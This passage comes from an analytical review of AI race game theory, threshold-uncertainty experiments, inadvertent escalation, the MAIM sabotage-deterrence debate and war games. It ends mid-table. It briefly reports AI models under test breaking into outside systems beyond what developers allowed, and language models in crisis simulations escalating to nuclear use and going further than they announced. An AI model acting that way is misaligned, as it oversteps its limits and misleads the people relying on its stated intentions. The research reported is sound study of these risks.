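*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about dangerous technology. Its players decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, before a rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *V* the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment and *D* each player's loss in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

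*pV − (1 − p)D − I* for the player who deploys, and *−(1 − p)D* for the one who is beaten to it.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a player deploys whenever *pV* exceeds *I*. If *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, players deploy for any prize above 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 2,000, the upper end rises to 512.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one, but it widens the range of prizes for which deployment is irrational for the players as a group.

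This result depends on comparing "I deploy" with "my rival deploys". The paper itself contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back can expect to survive. To see how much depends on the assumption, let *q* be the probability that nobody deploys if this player holds back. It then deploys only if

*pV > I + q(1 − p)D*.

With *q* at 0.1, the lowest prize that triggers deployment is 17.5 when *D* is 200 and 62.5 when *D* is 2,000. The size of the catastrophe matters again as soon as restraint has any chance of preventing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with perfect monitoring, a firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will stop too, so *q* is effectively 1. The papers therefore disagree mostly about whether rivals would match restraint, and much less about how bad the catastrophe would be.

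It also matters whether the race has already begun. The suicide-region paper discusses a model by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in that model decide before the race begins whether to join it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race is already under way and each player assumes its rival will accelerate. Two labs could move from the first situation to the second because they stopped believing in each other's restraint, even if the technology stayed the same.

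Differences in confidence can make fear of a catastrophe a reason to hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With *D* at 200, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 20, which is more than the cost of deployment. The player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The paper calls this gain the "saviour premium". Each player can believe its own system is the safer one, and the premium grows with the size of the disaster.

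### The most reckless player and the number of rivals

Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. In the worked race, suppose that only one firm thinks the hazard is half its true size. That firm will go to level 24 whatever its rival does. The better-informed firm will then go to 24 too, because the leader alone determines the hazard, and the follower can raise its profits by catching up without adding to the hazard.

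In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and only the loosest choice affects the risk. Any stricter player can therefore gain by relaxing, so all players end up with the same restrictions. The player who values winning most is the most reckless and determines which levels of activity can last.

How far they go depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose the more eager of two players values victory at only a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Suppose also that each player's chance of winning is proportional to its technology's strength raised to the power *k*, so a higher *k* favours the stronger technology more. Polborn's formula then gives a catastrophe probability of about 7 percent when *k* is 3 and 42 percent when it is 30. Both figures are for the safest equilibrium. There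 is always another equilibrium in which nobody accepts any restrictions.

With five players instead of two, the figures fall to about 4 and 32 percent, because a small step by one player is less likely to beat everybody else. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry among more firms raises the risk. Firms in this newer model split scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed industry total is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions do not directly reduce a player's payoff, and adding players does not change the resources spent on safety. Regulators therefore cannot rely on the number of labs having the same effect on risk in every case.

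Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race at a negative expected value only above a critical market size. Dziuda's explanation for this, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, resembles the reasoning behind the suicide region. But the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also choose how much to spend on safety, and their rivals respond. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, the others also slow down, and all can end up better off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI proves catastrophic, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

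### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each prefer a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all economically important work. Each state either pauses, which they treat as completely safe, or races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

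Whether states race or pause depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and chance plays only a small part in who wins. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that, both states race. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if a catastrophe were at least about 9 times as bad. Between these two figures the states face a problem of trust, since each would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race.

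Roussel and colleagues find that when one state is ahead, another outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races because that is its only chance. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

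Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium now looks limited, but argue that it is growing as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. Their evidence is expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutions. These show concern, but not how any government would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind a rival.

They also find that more uncertainty makes pausing attractive in more cases. Doubling their measure of uncertainty in the example above lowers the two cutoffs from 1.6 and 9 to about 0.8 and 2. They describe this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so it actually captures how much luck decides the winner. When luck matters more, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, so cutting corners is worth less.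 The risk from racing stays at 15 percent throughout, so their result doesn't support the idea that not knowing where danger begins makes states careful.

### Does an unlocated line make rivals careful?

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" suggests that rivals may stop well short of a threshold they cannot locate. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule can test this. Suppose the gain is still 0.12 per step and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range centred on 12.5. If the range ends at *u*, the hazard at level *x* within it is *1 / (u − x)*. Competing firms enter the range only if it is more than about 8.3 steps wide, and then stop about 8.3 steps before its upper end.

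| Where the threshold may lie | Where competing firms stop | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 12.5 | Just below 12.5 | 0% |
| Between 8.5 and 16.5 | 8.5 | 0% |
| Between 5 and 20 | 11.7 | 44% |
| Between 0 and 25 | 16.7 | 67% |

A little uncertainty works as Schelling's argument suggests. The firms stop at 8.5, four steps earlier than they would if they knew the line was at 12.5, and they run no risk. With a wide range, each step carries only a small part of the total danger, so the competitive gain justifies taking it. Firms that could agree on a common stop, or a single planner with the same incentives, would gain only 0.02 per step and would not enter any of these ranges. Wide uncertainty is therefore dangerous here because the firms are competing.

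Risky steps also serve different purposes in nuclear crises and technology races. A government that raises the risk of war wants its opponent to back down, and if the opponent does, the danger recedes. In the models of AI competition, firms take risky steps for the money or advantage the steps bring directly, rather than to frighten rivals, and the danger is a side effect. The fear these steps cause helps only if the rival can respond by stopping and the first firm can see that it has stopped.

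A higher level of known danger restrains rivals more reliably than uncertainty does, but not in every model. If the hazard in the worked race were twice as high and both firms knew it, they would stop at level 6 instead of 12, and the total risk would fall from 51 to 30 percent. In Polborn's example with steadily rising risk, players respond to a more dangerous technology by holding back just enough to keep the probability of catastrophe the same. In the suicide-region model, a larger disaster has no effect on restraint, or weakens it if each player thinks it is the safer developer. And if the hazard persists after firms stop, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race.

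All these results assume that players can assign probabilities to the danger, and most also assume that those probabilities are correct. None of the models covers ambiguity or the lasting effects of past actions.

Honest mistakes about the hazard can be enough to remove the firms' caution. Suppose each firm in the worked race is equally likely to estimate the hazard at half or twice its true size, and neither corrects its estimate after seeing what the other does. If both overestimate it, they stop at level 6, where the true risk is about 16 percent. But in three cases out of four, at least one firm underestimates the hazard, and both then go to level 24. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 75 percent, compared with 51 percent for two firms that know the hazard.

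## Laboratory experiments on groups facing an unknown threshold

The race models assume that players calculate correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Real people may be more generous or more fearful, or may miscalculate. Economists and psychologists have therefore given groups of volunteers a threshold to avoid, paid them according to the outcome, and varied what they knew about the threshold's location. Most of these researchers designed their experiments with climate change in mind. Players usually avoid the threshold by contributing money, so a contribution corresponds to restraint or spending on safety in an AI race.

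### Four versions of one game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play in groups of ten. Each student could give a joint project up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each, from an account of €1, and up to ten costing €1 each, from an account of €10. Each chip given paid every group member €0.05. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost €15. A separate €20 ensured that nobody lost money overall. The instructions did not mention the climate.

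After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real. Every member proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, and the whole group saw these non-binding messages. Members then chose their contributions at the same time.

Ten groups played each version of the game. In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. The other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after the players had chosen, with every value equally likely.

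| What the players knew | Mean target proposed | Mean group contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in 1 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | Catastrophe certain in 7 groups, 80–91% likely in 3 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The other two each failed because one member gave far less than pledged. With an unknown threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four, and the spin of a wheel resulted in catastrophe for all four.

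Players were also much less likely to keep their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when they didn't, about four in five gave less, even though they had proposed higher targets. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to give.

### Why the line matters more than the loss

Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine members give 15 chips each. If the tenth member gives nothing, they save €6 and forgo €0.75 in returns, a net gain of €5.25, but trigger the €15 loss. Giving 15 chips is therefore in each member's own interest as long as the others do the same. Economists call this a coordination game, because the players only need to trust each other to aim for the outcome they all prefer. The incentive to give remains when the size of the loss is uncertain, since even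 the smallest possible loss, €10, exceeds €5.25.

If the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the €0.05 return, that player gains €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The whole group gains €2 from the same chip, so it would do best to give all 200, but no selfish player would give an expensive one. Without expensive chips, the group cannot get past 100, so the cheap chips do nothing to prevent the catastrophe and lose money for the players who give them. The game is then a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back although all would be better off if everyone gave.

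The students were less selfish than this reasoning predicts. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was known, 36 percent gave exactly ten chips and only 30 percent gave none. They also understood the odds, since their average guesses about the threshold were close to its true average. Cautious players behaved no differently from bold ones. The incentives caused the collapse, so better education about the danger would probably not have prevented it.

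### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The same arithmetic gives a dividing line. A chip reduces its buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, so it pays for itself only if the width is at most

*loss / (cost of a chip − its return) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips*.

The competing firms in the worked race had a similar cutoff, at about 8.3 steps. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction on three narrower ranges, which they added to the 2012 results.

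| Where the threshold may lie | Mean group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 groups were safe, and 6 had a 30–80% chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | Catastrophe certain in all 10 groups |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | Catastrophe certain in all 10 groups |
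| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in 1 |

Cooperation held when the range of possible thresholds was 10 chips wide and failed when it was 20. The best group in the 140-to-160 version gave 139 chips, one short of the minimum that could have helped. If the result generalises, research that narrows a wide range of estimates may do little for cooperation until the range falls below a critical width.

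An uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups gave an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain threshold, and 151 with a certain one. Selfish players would give nothing if the threshold were absent or uncertain. The prospect of catastrophe under an uncertain threshold led a quarter of the players to buy some expensive chips, but nine of the ten groups were still certain to suffer it. Warnings about a catastrophe at an unknown point may therefore increase safety efforts but still leave them far too small.

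### Unknown odds

The race models leave out ambiguity. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested its effect on 180 students in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, then saw what the others had given. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

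Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the ambiguous version, a student in another room distributed 52 balls among these 13 values without knowing the purpose of the task, and a later draw from the balls decided the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

Mean contributions were €121 when groups knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds of each possible threshold, and €83 when they didn't know the odds either. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with two that knew only the odds and none that knew neither. Both kinds of uncertainty lowered contributions significantly. The evidence that unknown odds are worse than known odds is weaker, because the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for groups'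 first proposals and first-round contributions. However, controlling for these could understate the harm, since unknown odds may reduce total contributions partly by lowering these early proposals and contributions.

Under known odds, the groups gave almost exactly what a group acting as one would have given, so their lower contributions do not show that cooperation failed. A united group would have given €100 and accepted a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, because complete safety would have cost all its money, and the more it gave, the less it had left to protect. In the 2012 game, by contrast, a united group would have given 200 chips, and the real groups gave 77. Uncertainty can therefore do harm by making safety too expensive even for a united group, or by giving each member a reason to leave the cost to others. An agreement between rivals addresses only the second problem.

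First-round contributions predicted later ones much better than proposals did under ambiguity, but only somewhat better with known odds. The group with the lowest total, €26, gave €6 in the first round, while the most generous group under ambiguity gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Asked about fairness, 40 percent of players under ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent when the threshold was known. An early, visible and costly step seems to reassure others in a way that a statement of intent does not.

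### Early warnings

If uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation, a warning that narrows the uncertainty might restore cooperation in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, using nearly the same ten-round game. Three sets of groups began the game knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After round 5, one set unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another that it lay between $108 and $132.

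The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent with a known threshold, 42 percent with an uncertain one and no warning, 38 percent after the wide warning, and 61 percent after the narrow one. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

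Groups that received the narrow warning could have eliminated the risk of disaster for $132, or $22 per person. Only two of the ten did. Most groups treated the best estimate of the threshold as if it were exact. They aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which still left them an even chance of disaster.

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied this with 750 online participants in groups of five, with 25 groups playing each of six versions. Each player had 40 tokens and again faced a 90 percent loss. A threshold of 100 tokens required half of a group's money, and one of 150 required three quarters. Two sets of groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was now close to 150.

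| Where the threshold lay | Groups that gave at least 100 tokens | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 100 | 100% | – |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | – |
| Exactly at 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

The paper reports the 96 percent figure as 90 percent, but a 90 percent success rate is impossible with 25 groups. The paper's significance test matches 24 successes out of 25, which is 96 percent.

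When the threshold was easier to reach, uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions, contrary to the earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games. By their calculation, a fully cooperative group would give about 119 tokens when the threshold lies between 50 and 150, more than the 100 it would give to a known threshold. Uncertainty still made groups less safe, because a group that gives 100 tokens is safe if the threshold is known to be 100, but has only about an even chance if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

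When the threshold was harder to reach, uncertainty about it lowered contributions and cut the success rate from 64 to 28 percent. More than a third of the groups failed even when they knew exactly where the threshold was, so knowing it may not be enough when reaching it requires large contributions.

Both warnings made groups give much more in the second half of the game, but neither significantly increased the share that reached 150, compared with groups that had faced the 100-to-200 range from the start. The warnings came late, and a group that had given 60 tokens by halfway, about what the theory predicts, could reach 150 only by giving 90 of the 100 tokens its members were still allowed to give.

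The warnings in these games were also always true. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, discuss other explanations for the statistical signs that scientists read as evidence of an approaching tipping point. *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026) notes that many current detection methods are prone to false alarms. Players would probably respond less to a warning if they had to decide whether to believe it.

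### What carries over to AI competition

A €15 loss is trivial next to a catastrophe, but it is unclear whether such small stakes make the experiments too pessimistic or too optimistic. Larger losses can support cooperation even when the threshold is very uncertain. By the dividing-line formula, a loss of €95 per player would have made full cooperation a stable outcome in the 2012 game, where the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. But restraint also costs more outside the laboratory, and cooperation depends on how large the loss is relative to that cost. Nobody has measured the loss or the cost for AI developers well enough to say which side of the dividing line they are on.

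The games make cooperation look easier than it would be in AI competition because they offer no prize for winning. A player who held back chips saved money but did not gain customers or military power at the others' expense. If each chip held back had also earned its owner a €1 prize, the dividing line would have fallen from 15.8 chips to 7.7, and in theory cooperation would have failed even in the 145-to-155 version.

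The experiments test whether groups will pay enough to stay safe when they don't know where the threshold is. Because the players also learned at the end whether they had crossed it, the experiments provide no evidence about whether groups would notice a crossing.

Knowing the probabilities probably also helped the players cooperate. They watched a wheel or a draw of balls and could agree on the odds, while AI developers disagree about both the odds and the kind of danger. The ambiguity experiment, though small, suggests that not knowing the odds makes cooperation harder. Its players all knew equally little, so none of them could believe that their own information was better, as an AI developer might.

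In all these games, the group's total decided the outcome, so a generous member could make up for one who gave little. With AI, a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* points out that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds had left out cases where the weakest contribution decides the outcome, such as keeping terrorists out of a secure area.

AI developers also differ from the players in that they profit by advancing towards the threshold. Their situation is closer to that in older experiments on shared resources, where players claim parts of a common stock of unknown size and all get nothing if their claims exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg report in their review of this work that greater uncertainty led players to overestimate the stock and claim more, but only when the uncertainty increased a great deal. Dannenberg and colleagues list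 optimism among the proposed explanations. Of the laboratory results, this overestimation is the closest to the worry that AI rivals will think they can safely advance further than they can.

Most of the participants were students. Rocha and colleagues (2019) note that results from Western, educated and rich subjects may not hold for people who really depend on a shared resource. Executives and ministers also answer to investors or voters, and they can do things anonymous players cannot, such as sign a treaty with penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such a treaty for the climate, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

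An agreed limit on AI capability would similarly give rivals a line whose position they all know. But crossing it would not by itself cause a disaster, so the parties would have to create a penalty large enough to replace the fear that kept the groups cooperating at 150 chips.

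## Misjudged escalation: arguments and crisis simulations

Without an agreed limit on AI, each government must decide for itself what it will tolerate from others, and it may keep that decision secret or not have made it yet. The players in the laboratory games could not move the threshold by their behaviour, but a government's tolerance can shrink as its fears grow. A rival may exceed that tolerance with a step the rival considers minor.

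*Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses a definition under which a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants", so one side can cross a threshold that only the other recognizes. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side did not anticipate how the other would interpret its act.

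### Posen's account

The political scientist Barry Posen applied the idea to a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), describes how nuclear escalation could grow out of ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, without an accident or anyone wanting it.

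Posen's explanation has three parts. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another. The second is the fog of war, in which commanders have poor information and may assume the worst. The third is military doctrine that favours attacking early, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. Suppose a navy hunting enemy attack submarines also endangers the submarines that carry the enemy's nuclear missiles. The navy sees this as a conventional campaign, but its opponent sees its own ability to retaliate shrinking and may feel it has to use the missiles before it loses them.

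*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applies similar reasoning to Russia's war in Ukraine. It adds two risk factors, the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems and the deterioration of Russia's command and intelligence systems, which were also under attack. A government that loses its warning systems finds it harder to tell a limited strike from the start of a larger one.

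### The same pressures in AI competition

An intelligence service that breaks into an AI company to copy a model may see this as ordinary spying. But the access it needs for copying could also let it corrupt the model, and a victim who finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to copy or to corrupt. Sabotage of a data centre has the same problem as the submarine hunt. The attacker may want only to delay one training run by a few weeks, but the attack could also disable software that the victim's armed forces run in the same building.

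Cyber operations make it harder to tell who acted and on whose orders. AI models under test have already broken into real outside systems that their developers never meant them to reach. During a crisis, a government could mistake such an intrusion for an attack by another state.

A sudden lead can alarm a rival government without any hostile act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. By that reasoning, even improving security at an AI company could be dangerous, because it takes away the alternatives to war.

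### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using these fears as a source of restraint. They argue that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. States would threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

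*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a MAIM regime may emerge by default, and that the threat alone might lead countries to avoid provocative AI development. Under MAIM, a state has to act on a forecast and strike before its rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear state can deter an attack by promising to retaliate afterward.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would trigger that strike at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this red line comes too late and is too hard to see. A recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Automation also advances gradually, so a state could approach the line without taking any single step that clearly justified an attack. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress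 from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do and improvements made after testing can add abilities.

Wildeford likewise argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI differs from nuclear weapons because its red lines are unclear, outsiders can see little of its development, and victims of sabotage may struggle to identify the attacker.

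An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what states can see. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has secretly started a recursion. Its spies would raise an alarm in 90 percent of cases if this were true, and in 10 percent if it were false. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really has crossed the line is

*0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%*.

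About two alarms in three are therefore false. Suppose also that the government would lose 100 if its rival succeeded and 10 if it attacked, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. The government then attacks whenever it puts the chance of a recursion above 10 percent, so it attacks after every alarm and is usually wrong. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 percent, 83 percent of alarms would be correct.

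The rival cannot calculate this line because it doesn't know what the government fears, what the government expects to lose by attacking, or how good the government's spies are. If sabotage would avert only a quarter of the loss, the government would attack only above 40 percent and would ignore the first kind of alarm. Weak sabotage therefore makes a mistaken attack less likely, but also makes the threat a weaker deterrent.

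### Replies to the red-line objection

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If it turned out to be faster, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They accept that a trigger as vague as "AGI" would not work.

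The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Both sides would recognise an attack that blacked out a country, even if they were unsure what the response would be. Automating research, by contrast, is gradual and makes money at every stage. In the worked example of a race, firms stopped early when the possible positions of the threshold were close together and continued when they were far apart.

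Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply to the warning by RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute this to the race for superintelligence itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would have the same fears but would lack its proposed inspections and talks about red lines. The case for MAIM then rests largely on those inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but states need that access to know when to carry out the threat. It prefers red lines that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

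MAIM could also create new thresholds for states to cross by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that others could see as drastic escalation. If a rival did so while refusing transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of hostile intent. But a government might protect its data centres because it fears criminals or a third country, and refuse inspections to keep military secrets.

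Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if all other communication fails, early acts of sabotage will show a rival that it has crossed a line. This assumes that the rival will understand a limited attack as a limited message. American officials tested a similar assumption about nuclear weapons forty years earlier.

### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the United States ran a war game called Proud Prophet to test several strategies for limited nuclear war. More than 200 people took part, using real top-secret war plans, and Thomas Schelling helped design the game. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff John Vessey made decisions in the game, and the organisers concealed their participation.

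The team playing the Soviet Union mobilised under cover of a huge training exercise, much as some Soviet officials may have suspected NATO of doing during Able Archer 83 later that year. It then attacked Western Europe with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. On the fifth simulated day, with NATO's northern front close to collapse, Weinberger authorised the use of 11 nuclear artillery shells, each yielding less than a kiloton. The Soviet advance paused, but the Soviet team replied with its own nuclear artillery.

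For a few days both sides struck only near the front, and restraint seemed possible. Then the strikes spread to air bases and bridges, and both sides used larger warheads. They used a simulated hotline to explain that their strikes had limited aims, but neither trusted the other's messages. By the seventh day of nuclear fighting they had made hundreds of strikes, which destroyed Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland. The organisers estimated half a billion immediate deaths.

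The American strategy was based on the assumption that limited strikes would bring Soviet leaders to a ceasefire, but the Soviet team took them as an attack on its nation and honour. According to *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about William Langewiesche's *New York Times* article on the game, the war escalated much faster than the participants, including the Secretary of Defense, expected. Vessey spent the following years revising American war plans.

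Proud Prophet was a single game, so it cannot show how often such a war would escalate. Its scenario also put NATO close to defeat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, which made nuclear use likely. The Soviet players were Americans following an American summary of Soviet doctrine. The game shows that experienced officials could misjudge how a team of fellow Americans would react, but not that Soviet leaders would have reacted the same way.

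The blog post describes the result as unsurprising, because nuclear weapons leave little room for subtle strategy. If that is the explanation, the game is weaker evidence about AI sabotage, where states could send many smaller signals before anybody died. The failure of the hotline is more worrying for MAIM, because a state that had just damaged a rival's data centre would also have to persuade the rival that nothing worse was coming.

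### People playing governments in an AI race

In more recent games, people have played governments competing over AI. MIRI describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the US and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects secretly. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, a dynamic the MIRI essay calls stable. Its author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

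This is mild evidence that sabotage would neither lead quickly to war nor stop a race. But the essay describes its sample as limited, and it doesn't report the number of games or how often players misread each other. Players who expect a game about an AI race may also accept sabotage as part of it, whereas a real government would have to explain a burning data centre to its public.

### Language models as national leaders

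Researchers can run many more games when language models play the leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models of the time tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on the wording of the scenario.

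In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action from 30 described options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

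Twenty of the 21 games reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Payne's count of tactical use includes every action ranked above it, and some of those were threats, so models may have actually used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

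A model chose all-out nuclear war only once. GPT-5.2 reached it two other times by accident, because Payne's program sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had made the move learned of the replacement. The chance of a replacement was 5 to 15 percent for each nuclear-level action. At 10 percent, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident, so a leader who means to stop just short of the worst option may still reach it.

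The models often failed to predict escalation. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000, their predictions in games without a deadline were off by 85 to 149 points on average. Across all games, when they underestimated an opponent, they did so by an average of 135 to 179 points, depending on the model. In one game, after 18 turns of restrained play by GPT-5.2, Gemini predicted that it would launch a purely conventional offensive on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wide nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

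At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time, but in the middle of the scale it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Opponents could see this record and still didn't adapt. A rival that keeps its word in minor conflicts may therefore give false confidence about how it will act in more serious ones.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

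### How much the rules and prompts decided

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour completely.

| GPT-5.2 | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
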